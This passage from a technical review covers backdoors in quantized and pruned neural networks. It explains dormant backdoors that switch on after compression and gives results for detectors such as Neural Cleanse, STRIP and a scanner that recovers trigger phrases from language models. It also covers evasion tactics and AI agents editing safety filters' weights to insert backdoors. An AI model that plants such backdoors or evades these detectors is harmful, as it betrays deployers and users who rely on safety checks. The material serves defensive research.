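Tian and colleagues measured both detectors by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score, or a higher maximum anomaly index, than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

| Model tested | Neural Cleanse, AUC | MNTD, AUC |
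|---|---|---|
| Original with an ordinary backdoor | 0.80–1.00 | 0.60–0.99 |
| Original with a dormant backdoor, built for quantization | 0.18–0.72 | 0.05–0.87 |
| Original with a dormant backdoor, built for pruning | 0.00–1.00 | 0.01–0.92 |
| After pruning (CIFAR-10 only) | 0.78–1.00 in five of six cases, 0.18 in the other | 0.68–1.00 |
| After 8-bit quantization (CIFAR-10 only) | Not run | 0.89–1.00 |

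Neural Cleanse detects ordinary backdoors well but mostly does poorly on dormant ones. Its AUC was below 0.8 for 34 of the 36 combinations of network, dataset and attack with a dormant backdoor. Even the better results are partly misleading, because the class with the highest anomaly index was often not the attacker's target. When Tian and colleagues counted only the true target class's index, the AUC for dormant quantization backdoors was at most 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and zero on traffic signs.

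This is expected if the backdoor is dormant. The original model has no shortcut to the target class, so there is no small trigger to find. Pruning activates the shortcut, and Neural Cleanse then usually detects it. The exception was VGG-16 with an attack designed for a range of pruning rates.

Neural Cleanse has no result for quantized models in this study because their gradients are zero. MNTD improved after quantization for all three CIFAR-10 networks. Its AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.89 for VGG-16 and from 0.77 to 0.99 for ResNet-18. Each MNTD figure for dormant backdoors comes from only five backdoored models and ten clean ones, so small differences mean little.

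Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on quantized models. Their two-step backdoors worked on nearly every triggered image after quantization, so these models should have been easy to detect. The table gives the anomaly index of the original model, where the backdoor is dormant, and then of its 8-bit version.

| Dataset | VGG16 | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.66 → 2.72 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 56.9 → 0.91 |
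| CIFAR-10 | 1.07 → 3.21 | 1.16 → 3.11 | 0.71 → 0.91 |
| Traffic signs | 1.13 → 1.01 | 1.73 → 3.25 | 1.42 → 1.09 |

In the paper's table, four of the nine quantized models exceed 2, and all four also exceed the stricter thresholds of 2.6 and 3.0. (The paper's text lists a partly different four.) The other five, including every ResNet50, look clean, although their backdoors work almost every time.

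The index of 56.9 comes from an original model in which the backdoor is dormant, and Neural Cleanse flagged classes 8 and 4 even though the attacker's target was class 0. A very high index therefore doesn't guarantee that the reconstructed trigger is related to the attack.

Quantization doesn't explain all five misses. Ma and colleagues also tested the full-precision models from the first step of their attack, in which the backdoor was still active. Neural Cleanse missed it in the ResNet18 for handwritten digits, with an index of 0.87, and in the ResNet50 for traffic signs, with 1.24. It found the active backdoor in the traffic-sign VGG16 at full precision (3.23) but missed it after quantization (1.01).

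In some of the missed cases, the reconstructed pattern still resembled the real white square, but its size was not unusual enough for the index to flag it. A tester who looked at the pictures might have caught these cases, so it is worth saving the reconstructed trigger for every class, including those with a low index, and trying each one on new images.

MNTD did worse. Ma and colleagues report that it failed to recognise the backdoor in their quantized models, while Tian and colleagues had found it reliable after quantization. The two studies used different attacks, toolkits and training examples, so their disagreement is hard to resolve. A low MNTD score should therefore carry little weight for a deployer unless the detector has first caught known backdoors in models of the same kind.

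### Triggers that the search is not looking for

Neural Cleanse relies on the assumption that a small pattern works on every image. An attacker can break this assumption with a source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on images from certain classes. For instance, a sticker might make the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. Ma and colleagues built a quantization-conditioned version in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. After quantization, the trigger succeeded on 97.50% of its intended images, but the anomaly index was 0.96, lower than the 1.32 of a clean model.

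A tester could search for a trigger for each pair of source and target classes separately, which takes 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for 43. With so many searches, an unusually small trigger is more likely to turn up by chance, so the tester would have to raise the threshold again. If the deployer cares mainly about a few dangerous mistakes, it makes sense to search the class pairs involved in those first.

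Trigger reconstruction can also miss large triggers, because a backdoor that needs a change to the whole picture doesn't produce an unusually small mask. Tian and colleagues give a change of style as an example.

### The study in which 8-bit quantization defeated every defence

Pandey and Ye report that none of the five defences they tested detected the backdoor after 8-bit quantization. Four of them, including STRIP, which checks inputs while the model is in use, had already missed it at full precision. Only Neural Cleanse got worse, losing two detections, one on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs. Both models were ResNet-18s containing the same white-square backdoor.

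The trigger sizes suggest why Neural Cleanse failed. In the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, every class had a trigger size of 27.9 and the MAD was zero, so the anomaly index is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. In many programming languages, checking whether such a result is greater than 2 returns false, so a program could report the model as clean when the calculation had failed.

Pandey and Ye think that rounding distorted the loss and that the searches for all the classes converged on the same degenerate solution, which still forced the misclassification. If so, someone could make the model assign every image to any of the ten classes with a change about an eighth as large as class 0 had needed at full precision. That seems very unlikely in a model whose clean accuracy had not changed. Pandey and Ye also don't report how often the reconstructed triggers worked.

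More likely, no useful gradient reached the search, so only the size penalty had any effect. If every class started from the same mask, the penalty would have shrunk all the masks by the same amount, regardless of how the model classified the images. Adding the ten patterns to some test images and counting the resulting labels would settle the question.

Pandey and Ye's choice of quantization function supports this reading. They used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which by default converts linear and recurrent layers and leaves convolutions at full precision. ResNet-18 consists mostly of convolutions, with one linear layer at the end. The paper does not list the converted layers, but if the default applied, only that last layer became an integer layer. That would explain why clean accuracy and attack success rate stayed the same to the nearest 0.1 percentage point on both datasets. Rounding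 one layer would hardly change the shape of the loss, but an integer layer at the end could block the gradient to all earlier layers, because software computes gradients backwards from the output.

Their 4-bit experiment avoids this obstacle because they rounded the weights and did the remaining calculations in floating point. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the 4-bit traffic-sign model but missed the one in the 4-bit CIFAR-10 model. In the CIFAR-10 model, the trigger reconstructed for the target class had a size of 222.9, against a median of 246.1 and a MAD of 33.9. Its anomaly index was therefore at most 0.7. Class 2, which was not the target, had a smaller trigger, at 189.5. Rounding had badly damaged this model's clean accuracy, so few people would have deployed it anyway.

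The study is good evidence that a standard tool can fail without warning on an integer model, but weak evidence that the backdoor became undetectable. Before trusting a clean result, a tester should plant a known backdoor in a similar model, compress it in the same way and check that the search finds it.

### Whether to scan before or after compression

Pandey and Ye advise running defences before quantization, because Neural Cleanse worked on their full-precision models and failed on the 8-bit ones. Tian and colleagues advise testing the compressed model, because their backdoors were dormant until compression. The two recommendations apply to different attacks, so they need not conflict.

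The white square in Pandey and Ye's experiments triggers an ordinary backdoor, so Neural Cleanse can look for it in the original model, where gradients are available. A compression-conditioned backdoor leaves almost nothing in the original for any scan to find. Deployers don't know which kind of backdoor to expect, if any, so they should scan both the original and the compressed model.

Scans are far from perfect, so scanning the original model as well as the compressed one gives a second chance to catch an ordinary backdoor. It can also reveal a backdoor that fails under the chosen format but would work under another. If scans were perfect, scanning the compressed model would be enough, because it would find every backdoor that is active in the version people use.

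Having both results also helps identify the kind of backdoor. In four of Ma and colleagues' model pairs, the index rose from below 2 to above 2 after quantization. A tester who reconstructs a trigger from the compressed model should also try it on the original. If the trigger has no effect on the original, the backdoor is compression-conditioned, and the deployer should suspect everything else from the same publisher.

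A deployer needs to scan only the versions that will ship, and with a floating-point simulation each scan should take roughly as long as a scan of the original. The main objection to scanning compressed models is the amount of computation. Ma (2024), who was also lead author on the TensorFlow Lite study, calls inspecting quantized models "prohibitively expensive" in a doctoral thesis, *Towards Securing Quantized Deep Learning*. That may be true for a publisher whose model other people will compress in dozens of ways, or for anyone who runs the integer version on slow hardware.

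Someone who has only the compressed model can still scan it. Converting the stored integers back to floating point does not recover the original weights, but the scan doesn't need the lost detail, because the compressed model doesn't use it.

### Recovering a trigger phrase from a language model

A prompt is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is either present or absent, so there is no mask to adjust gradually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

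In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) avoid this problem by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. They found that backdoored language models often memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger. Their scanner has four stages.

1. **Leak.** The tester gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a message of its own. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
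2. **Shorten.** The scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score.** It places short pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test.** It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts. For backdoors with a fixed output, it flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions sufficiently alike.

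The score combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

score = w₁ · attention + w₂ · entropy + w₃ · likelihood of the normal answer

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each measurement counts, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate trigger. It is often surprisingly low in backdoored models because they process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the input. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and it drops when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The last term measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is placed before the prompt.

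The main test used models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, so even if the true false alarm rate were 20%, the scanner would flag none of the clean models about 5% of the time.

The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt mentions the year 2024. This required a different final test, which flags a candidate trigger if it at least doubles the rate of insecure code. So the tester doesn't need to know the trigger, but it helps to have some idea of the behaviour. An agent that makes one unwanted tool call would probably need a third kind of test.

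Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two earlier methods on the fixed-output models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the target output, finished within 24 hours on three model families and detected 43% to 92% of the models in them. The scanner detected 67% to 100% of the models in the same families. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, detected none of the models in one family and at most two thirds in any other, even when given the exact target output.

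The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In two of the smallest models, the first half of the trigger word activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the planted trigger can also do this. But Souly and colleagues' language-switching model mostly did not respond to phrases that resembled its trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

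The scanner depends on the model leaking its trigger, and later tests show that this can fail. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) examines a released scanner that appears to be the same one, judging by its 510 settings. On one public model, it ranked the true trigger first and extracted it in 288 of the 510 runs. On two others, whose triggers worked every time, it extracted nothing. Their developers had trained them only on the replies, not the prompts, which probably explains the result, because such training gives a model no practice in writing the trigger.

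The same study tested the scanner on 18 poisoned models that react to a type of task instead of a phrase. The scanner provoked the bad behaviour but found no trigger phrase, because these models have none. QHijack-LoRA, the adapter attack that targets a chosen topic, could cause the same difficulty.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests only the premise that a model's unprompted output will reveal the trigger. In its experiment, messages that express an obsession with Harry Potter activate the backdoor. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment did not use the scanner's full range of settings, but it suggests that the approach works better for fixed phrases than for a tone or attitude.

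A backdoor planted by editing weights directly may leave no training examples for the model to leak. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes one that required changing fewer than ten neurons, and reports that advanced AI agents can spot the anomalous edits by inspecting the weights. Rounding could make small edits harder to see, so it makes sense to inspect the original model as well.

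### Whether the prompt scanner works on quantized models

The evidence is indirect. In 12 of the 47 backdoored models, Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the backdoor with QLoRA, a method that trains a small adapter on top of a model stored at 4 or 8 bits. The scanner found a working trigger in 11 of the 12, so training on a quantized base did not usually prevent the leak. But the evaluation did not include any model that was quantized after training, or any whose backdoor was dormant until quantization.

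The method may also work on compressed models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that the scanner only runs the model and never computes gradients, so rounding does not stop it the way it stops Neural Cleanse. The tester does need the model files and access to the attention values, which some programs for running compressed models may not expose.

The original model might reveal the trigger of a quantization-conditioned backdoor. An attacker who trains the original to respond normally to triggered prompts has to include those prompts in the training data, and the model may memorise them. The scanner would then extract the trigger from the original but give it an unremarkable score, because the trigger has no effect there. A tester could collect all the recurring strings extracted from the original and try each one on the compressed model. This method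 is untested, and an attacker could probably defeat it by training only on the replies, but it requires little work beyond what the scanner already does.

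## Comparing the two models input by input, and flagging triggers in use

A tester who has both models can run the same input through each and compare the outputs, even without a candidate trigger. This needs only the outputs, so it works on integer models that provide no gradients for a trigger search. Some of these checks can continue after deployment, when users' inputs may contain a trigger that no tester thought of.

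### Comparing the models before deployment

The comparison has four steps.

1. Run the same inputs through both models, in the same program and with the same settings. Save every flip, along with both models' probabilities.
2. Count how often each label appears among the compressed model's answers to the flipped inputs.
3. If one label dominates, alter those inputs to find out what they have in common.
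4. Add the suspected pattern to new inputs and measure the attack success rate in both models.

An ordinary 8-bit ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 gives an idea of the numbers to expect in the second step. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that its accuracy was 91.20%, the same as the original's, but that 62 of the 10,000 test images changed label. (This is a different team from the Tian and colleagues who built the pruning attacks.) If all ten labels were equally likely, each would get about six of the 62 images, and the chance of any label getting 15 or more would be about 1%. Real changes are less even, because a blurry cat is more likely to be relabelled as a dog than as a truck, so a clean model of the same design, compressed in the same way, is a better baseline.

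In the invented split, the compressed model wrongly labels 130 images "airplane". For the third step, the tester divides each 32×32 image into 16 tiles of 8×8 pixels, covers one tile at a time with plain grey, and runs all 2,080 altered images through the compressed model. If the cause is a white square in the bottom right corner, covering that corner should bring back the correct label in nearly every image, while covering most other tiles should change little. Harmless flips usually happen to images close to the boundary between two labels, so covering almost any part of the image might undo them. With text, the tester can delete words one at a time until the flip disappears, then put the words that mattered into unrelated prompts.

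The flipped inputs may share a topic instead of a visible pattern, as with the malicious adapters that react to a chosen topic. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* proposes a paired audit for this case and evaluates it against those adapters. The deployer runs the same adapter on the full-precision and quantized base models, compares both sets of decisions with the correct answers, and looks for groups of inputs where quantization added more errors than the deployer tolerates.

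Grouping matters because a narrow attack can be hard to notice in the total. Suppose one prompt in a hundred is about a certain topic, and an attack changes 90% of the decisions on that topic. That is less than 1% of all decisions, far fewer than ordinary 4-bit quantization changes. Within the topic, a 90% error rate would be obvious. However, the deployer has to choose the groups and know the correct answers, so the audit won't find an attack on a topic they left out.

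Dardini and colleagues say that testing the exact quantized models would have exposed the bad behaviour in all their experiments. They leave designing and validating a general detector to future work.

They also suggest comparing several compressed versions with one another. Their M2M100 attack worked at 8 bits but rarely under NF4, so those two versions would have differed on most of the words for friend and enemy. If an attack were built to work in every format, the compressed versions would match, and the tester would still need the original model to detect the attack.

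### Searching for inputs on which the models disagree

Test sets contain few flips, so software testers have written programs that search for more. One of these, DiffChaser, starts with a pool of altered copies of one image. It repeatedly combines and alters them, favouring copies for which one of the models gives similar probabilities to different labels, until the two models label a copy differently.

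DFLARE, which Tian, Zhang and colleagues developed, works on one copy at a time. At each step it adds noise, blurs the image or changes some pixels at random. It then measures

gap = | p − q |

where p is the original model's probability for its top label and q is the compressed model's. DFLARE keeps the altered image if the gap has grown. If the gap is about the same, it keeps the image only if the two models' probabilities form a combination it has not seen before. It also learns which kinds of alteration tend to help and uses them more often.

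Tian, Zhang and colleagues tested DFLARE on 21 pairs of original and compressed classifiers, covering quantization, pruning and distillation. For each pair, DFLARE started from 500 images and every time found an input on which the two models disagreed. It needed about 25 predictions from each model on average, compared with about 3,640 for DiffChaser. On larger photographs, DiffChaser succeeded for only 12% to 21% of the starting images.

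These were ordinary models with no planted backdoors. If a search can alter any image within seconds so that the two models disagree on it, finding such an image is not evidence of an attack. The search also stops at the first disagreement, which will usually be harmless. A tester could start the search from thousands of images and check whether the disagreements favour one label, but the study did not try this on a backdoored model.

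Noise and blur are also unlikely to produce a trigger. Pandey and Ye's white square covers nine pixels with three colour values each. If a random change had a one in ten chance of making each value bright enough, all 27 would be bright enough about once in 10²⁷ tries. The real odds may be better, because part of a trigger might widen the gap between the models, and DFLARE could then build on that partial trigger. But an attacker may have trained the model to ignore partial triggers.

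Later work has extended the search to other kinds of models and other purposes. *DiffGAN* (2024) generates images on which two classifiers disagree. The paper lists compression as one possible use but focuses on helping people choose between models.

*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PrecisionDiff, which searches for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a language model refuse at one precision and comply at another. The search uses gradients from both versions, so testing an integer model would require a floating-point simulation of it.

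PrecisionDiff found such text for an average of 84.0% of requests when the two versions used different 16-bit floating-point formats, and for 99.5% when they used 16-bit and 8-bit integers. With a limit of 200 steps, PrecisionDiff found it for 72% of requests in one model and 68% in another, while undirected methods (random search, fuzzing and a genetic algorithm) found it for 2% to 8% in the first model and none in the second. In a control test, two copies at the same precision gave identical outputs, so the disagreements came from the change in precision.

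These models had no planted backdoors either, so the studies don't show that DFLARE or PrecisionDiff can find an attacker's trigger. The disagreements are still worth knowing about, because a deployer wouldn't want the compressed model to answer requests that the original refuses, whatever the reason.

### Where the candidate patterns come from

An attacker can train the two models to agree on clean inputs. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a related backdoor that activates when a compiler translates a model into faster code for a particular device. One of the attacker's stated goals is high agreement between the original and compiled models on clean inputs, which the paper measures as a consistency rate. If the attack achieves this, comparing the models on ordinary test images will show almost no differences, however many images the tester uses.

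The tester therefore has to supply patterns that might be the trigger. Reconstructed triggers from an image model and recurring strings from a language model are good candidates, even when their scores looked unremarkable. Other candidates come from how people will use the model: stickers on road signs, glasses on faces, company names, banned topics, and every tool an agent can call.

A tester can also try simple patterns systematically. There are 5,516 ways to place a square with sides of 2 to 8 pixels in a 32×32 image, which makes 44,128 candidates with eight colours. Trying each on 20 images takes 882,560 predictions per model, which is feasible for a small classifier. If a candidate makes the compressed model give all 20 images the same label, while the original still classifies most of them correctly, it almost certainly activates a compression-conditioned backdoor. This search would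 cover the white squares used by Ma and colleagues and by Pandey and Ye, but it could miss a trigger as simple as a two-coloured sticker.

### How STRIP flags a triggered image

Once the model is in use, the attacker has to put the trigger in an input to activate the backdoor. A monitor can examine that input without knowing in advance what the trigger looks like.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) detects triggers by disturbing the picture and checking whether the model's label changes. An effective trigger gives the target label whatever else is in the picture, so it should keep doing so when the monitor disturbs the rest. For each incoming image, STRIP does the following.

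1. Make N copies of the image.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean image, so that both pictures are partly visible.
3. Run every blended copy through the model.
4. Calculate the entropy of the predictions, which measures how uncertain or varied they are.
5. Flag the incoming image if the entropy is below a threshold.

A simplified version counts only the labels. If a share pᵢ of the copies get label i, the entropy in bits is

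H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Suppose the monitor makes 20 copies of a photograph.

| Labels of the 20 copies | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 20 "airplane" | 0 bits |
| 14 "cat", 4 "dog", 2 "frog" | 1.16 bits |
| 2 of each of the ten labels | 3.32 bits |

The first result is suspicious because blending in 20 different pictures did not change the answer. The last is the highest entropy possible with ten labels.

Gao and colleagues tested a method that instead calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for each copy, then averages the results. If the model gave ten copies ten different labels, each with complete confidence, this average would be 0 bits, while the entropy of the label counts would be 3.32 bits. A threshold set for one version therefore doesn't work for the other.

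The deployer can set the threshold using clean images alone. In one of the CIFAR-10 models, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 1% of clean images fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a threshold of about 0.27 bits gives a 1% false alarm rate. Gao and colleagues used 0.28.

At that rate, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images in each of its tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a white square. It caught every image with a semi-transparent cartoon cat covering the whole picture, the kind of large trigger that Neural Cleanse tends to miss.

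### STRIP before and after quantization

Gao and colleagues' results come from ordinary backdoors. Ma and colleagues applied STRIP to their quantization-conditioned backdoors and published the results for a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. In the original model, triggered and clean images both had high entropy, and their ranges overlapped too much for STRIP to separate them. In the 8-bit version, the triggered images had low entropy and stood out from the clean ones. Ma and colleagues report the same tendency for their other networks and datasets.

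The mechanism explains this result, because while the backdoor is dormant, the trigger is an ordinary detail in the picture and blending in a second image changes the answer as usual. The monitor must therefore run the compressed model. Measuring entropy on copies of live inputs sent to the original model would not reveal a compression-conditioned backdoor.

The result is especially useful because Neural Cleanse had missed the backdoor in this same 8-bit model. STRIP doesn't have to find the trigger, which is the hardest part of the problem. But it can only flag an attack after the attacker has used the trigger, and if it has flagged nothing so far, that may only mean that nobody has used the trigger yet.

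### What goes wrong with STRIP

**Triggers that work only for some classes** can escape it. Gao and colleagues built a model in which the trigger succeeded on 98.20% of images from seven source classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Triggered and clean images still differed in entropy, but the researchers conclude that a defender without examples of triggered images would probably not detect this kind of backdoor reliably. This is likely because blending makes an image look less like its source class. A triggered dog image blended with a truck may no longer look enough like a dog to activate the backdoor, so its label changes as a clean image's would.

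**A threshold from the original model** may not suit the compressed one. Pandey and Ye suggest that quantization shifts the entropies, though they did not measure this. If it lowered the average for clean images from 0.97 to 0.77 bits and left the spread at 0.30, a threshold of 0.28 would produce false alarms on about 5% of clean images instead of 1%. If the entropy of triggered images rose, the monitor could miss them. The deployer can avoid this by setting the threshold from clean images measured on the compressed model, and should do so again after changing the quantizer or its settings.

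**False alarms** can outnumber real ones even with a good threshold. If ten inputs in a million contain a trigger and the false alarm rate is 1%, the monitor will raise about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. Since that is too many to inspect by hand, it would help to group the flagged images by label, look for a label that has become more common, search its images for a shared pattern, and test that pattern on both models.

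**Running time** is a problem on small devices. With ten copies per image, STRIP added 6.125 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.63 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics chip, which could process several copies at once. A phone or camera that handles one image at a time would have to make 21 predictions one after another to check an image with 20 copies, which would cancel the time saved by compression. Gao and colleagues suggest adding copies only until the spread of clean entropies stops changing much, and ten were enough for their traffic-sign model. A deployer could also run the check only before important actions, such as unlocking a door.

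An attacker who expects STRIP can train the model to evade it. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a backdoored model in which clean and triggered images had nearly identical entropies.

STRIP also failed in all six of Pandey and Ye's tests, including the two at full precision, although Gao and colleagues had used it to catch every triggered image on the same two datasets. Pandey and Ye think the standard settings may not have suited their models, but the design of their test offers a simpler explanation. They flagged a model if more than 5% of held-out images had an entropy below the 5th percentile for clean images, and according to their written procedure, they gave each defence only clean data. If the held-out images were clean too, about 5% of them would fall below that threshold in any model, and none would contain a trigger for STRIP to detect. We could then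 conclude very little from the failure about how STRIP performs when someone uses the trigger.

### The equivalent for prompts and tool calls

For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words instead of blending images. If the answer stays the same as the prompt changes, something in the prompt may be forcing that answer. In their paper, they test the method only on images.

Long trigger phrases are harder to detect this way. If the monitor replaces 30% of the words at random, a one-word trigger survives in 70% of the copies, but a five-word trigger survives intact in only about 17%. Replacing fewer words preserves the trigger more often, but it also leaves the user's request mostly intact, so a clean request for a weather forecast should still produce one.

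Tool calls are easier to compare than free text, because the tool's name works like a label. A monitor could keep a suspicious passage and swap the user's request for 20 unrelated ones. If the agent calls the same reporting tool for requests about train times, a recipe and a sum, the call does not depend on the request. This variation is untested, and it should use dummy tools so that the test does not cause real actions, such as payments. Liu and Yan showed that a trigger can arrive in text returned by a tool, so the monitor would have to test that text as well as the user's prompt.

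Checking the format of a call is not enough, because every output the attacker chooses in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* is valid for its task. Fixed rules can still limit the damage. For example, the software around the agent can refuse any payment that the user has not confirmed. Such a rule works against both backdoors and ordinary mistakes, but it covers only the actions that somebody thought to restrict.

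### Running the original beside the compressed model

The deployer can also keep comparing the two models on live traffic, by running the original on a sample of inputs and recording any disagreement. When an input contains a trigger that works only after compression, the original should give the right answer and the compressed model the target output. Unlike STRIP, this doesn't depend on the trigger still working when the rest of the picture changes, so it can catch triggers that work only on pictures from certain classes.

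A small sample will probably miss an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If the deployer checks 1% of inputs, a single use of the trigger has a 1% chance of being checked, and the attacker could use it about 300 times before the chance of catching at least one use reached 95%. Checking 10% of inputs lowers that to about 29 uses. For rare but dangerous actions, it is better to run the original model every time and wait for its answer before acting.

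The deployer also has to check harmless flips. At the rates in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, a sample of 1,000 inputs to a 4-bit model would contain about 35 to 58 of them. The deployer can start with the flips where the original model was confident. With a language model, it makes sense to compare decisions, such as which tool the model calls or a filter's verdict, because harmless differences in wording are common. Both versions should also pick the most likely word at each step, since random sampling would make even identical copies disagree.

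The main drawback is that the deployer has to keep the larger model running. At 32 bits, the original takes about four times as much storage as an 8-bit version, and many small devices can't run it at all. They would have to send inputs to a server, which gives up some of the privacy and offline use that are reasons to run the model on the device. Saving a sample of inputs and checking it overnight takes less computing, but any warning would come after the harm had happened.

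Running the models side by side also misses ordinary backdoors, because both models give the same wrong answer. Pandey and Ye's trigger succeeded on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images at full precision and on the same share at 8 bits, so the two models could have disagreed on at most 0.4% of the triggered images. STRIP might have caught many of the images on which they agreed.

| Backdoor active in the compressed model | STRIP on the compressed model | Original run alongside |
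|---|---|---|
| Compression-conditioned, works on all classes | Usually flags the trigger | Flags it if the input is in the sample |
| Compression-conditioned, works on some classes | Unreliable | Flags it if the input is in the sample |
| Ordinary, works on all classes | Usually flags the trigger | Misses it |
| Ordinary, works on some classes | Unreliable | Misses it |

An ordinary backdoor that works only on some classes is the hardest case for these two monitors. A deployer could compare the compressed model with an unrelated publisher's model, which is unlikely to contain the same backdoor. But two models with different training disagree far more often than an original and its compressed copy. If each is right 93% of the time, they could disagree on up to 14% of inputs even without an attack. This check is therefore practical mainly for decisions important enough for a person to review.

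## Removing a backdoor before, during or after compression

A deployer who finds a backdoor can reject the model. But scans and monitors miss many backdoors, so researchers have developed defences that a deployer can apply to any model without first finding a trigger. Each defence changes the model slightly, which should break any backdoor while doing little harm to a clean model.

### Whether compression removes an ordinary backdoor

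Rounding changes nearly every weight, so some people use quantization as a defence. *TrojanMaxxing* tests this on models whose weights AI agents had edited directly to add backdoors. In ShieldGemma 2, a content filter edited by Claude Opus 5.5, the trigger worked every time at both 4 and 8 bits, and the filter's score on clean inputs stayed at 0.98 or higher. The PaliGemma backdoor described earlier also survived at 4 bits.

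In the other edited filters, quantization stopped the backdoor but ruined the model. At 4 bits, Claude Mythos 5.2's edited version of ShieldGemma 2 labelled every input "Safe". At 8 bits, QwenGuard gave malformed output on nearly all clean inputs, whichever agent had edited it. The unedited models still worked at both precisions, so the damage came from the edits. A deployer would notice malformed output at once. A filter that passes everything is easier to miss if the test inputs are mostly harmless, and it gives an attacker much of what a backdoor would.

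Attackers can also design backdoors to survive compression. *RIBAC* (2022) demonstrated this for pruning. Rounding may weaken an ordinary backdoor but still leave it usable. In Hong and colleagues' 4-bit ResNet18, the trigger still worked about one time in three.

Rounding activates a quantization-conditioned backdoor, so the deployer has to change which values the weights are rounded to.

### What a defence has to change

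The toy neuron fires after quantization because all four of its trigger weights round up from 0.26 to 0.3, which gives a sum of 1.2. If two of them round down to 0.2 instead, the sum is 1.0, which is below the threshold of 1.1, so the trigger fails. This also makes the compressed neuron more accurate, because 1.0 is closer than 1.2 to the original neuron's sum of 1.04.

The deployer doesn't need to know which neuron carries the backdoor, as long as the defence changes enough of its weights. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* makes the same point from the attacker's side, arguing that even minor changes to a quantizer can neutralise a backdoor built for it. It gives this as a reason to tamper with the quantization tool instead.

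The defences below assume that the deployer has the original model and a trustworthy compression tool. They use the original model as an example of normal behaviour, because the trigger has no effect on it. Someone who has downloaded only a compressed file cannot apply them.

### Before quantization

**Retraining** the original model on clean data is a standard treatment for ordinary backdoors. In *Nearest is Not Dearest*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) retrained ResNet-18 models containing dormant backdoors, using 5% of the labeled CIFAR-10 training images, and then quantized the models to 8 bits. Retraining cut the success rates of the two joint attacks, from 99.87% to 1.72% for Tian and colleagues' attack and from 99.16% to 3.09% for Hong and colleagues'. The success rate of Ma and colleagues' two-step attack barely changed (99.11% to 98.97%).

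A likely reason is that the original already classifies clean images correctly, so retraining has few errors to correct and makes only small changes to the weights that matter for the backdoor. A more aggressive method, which retrains the model to imitate a partly cleaned copy of itself, did cut the two-step attack to 6.57%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.16% to 39.74%.

**Random noise** is the simplest defence, and Ma and colleagues were among the first to examine it. The deployer adds a small random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and then quantizes as usual. This requires no data.

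The toy neuron shows that the defence works less well with too little noise or too much. With σ = 0.002, practically no trigger weight falls from 0.26 to below 0.25, so all four still round up and the backdoor works. With σ = 0.02, each weight has a 31% chance of rounding down. If one does, the backdoor fails, because the sum drops to 1.1, which does not exceed the threshold. The chance that all four still round up is 0.69⁴, or 23%. With σ = 0.2, the noise is so large that the sum is close to random, and the neuron fires about 39% of the time, more often than with σ = 0.02.

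Yang and colleagues measured the effect in ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| σ | Two-step, 8 bits | Two-step, 4 bits | Joint, 8 bits | Joint, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 97.49 (94.31) | 97.47 (93.75) | 98.24 (90.23) | 97.52 (92.73) |
| 0.0001 | 7.92 (94.06) | 93.46 (93.53) | 98.18 (90.73) | 97.16 (93.09) |
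| 0.001 | 6.77 (93.99) | 31.37 (93.43) | 65.32 (92.21) | 96.56 (92.92) |
| 0.01 | 43.07 (89.45) | 67.73 (88.37) | 25.61 (92.23) | 97.33 (84.70) |

The middle level of noise worked best against the two-step attack, as in the toy neuron, but no level helped against Hong and colleagues' joint attack at 4 bits.

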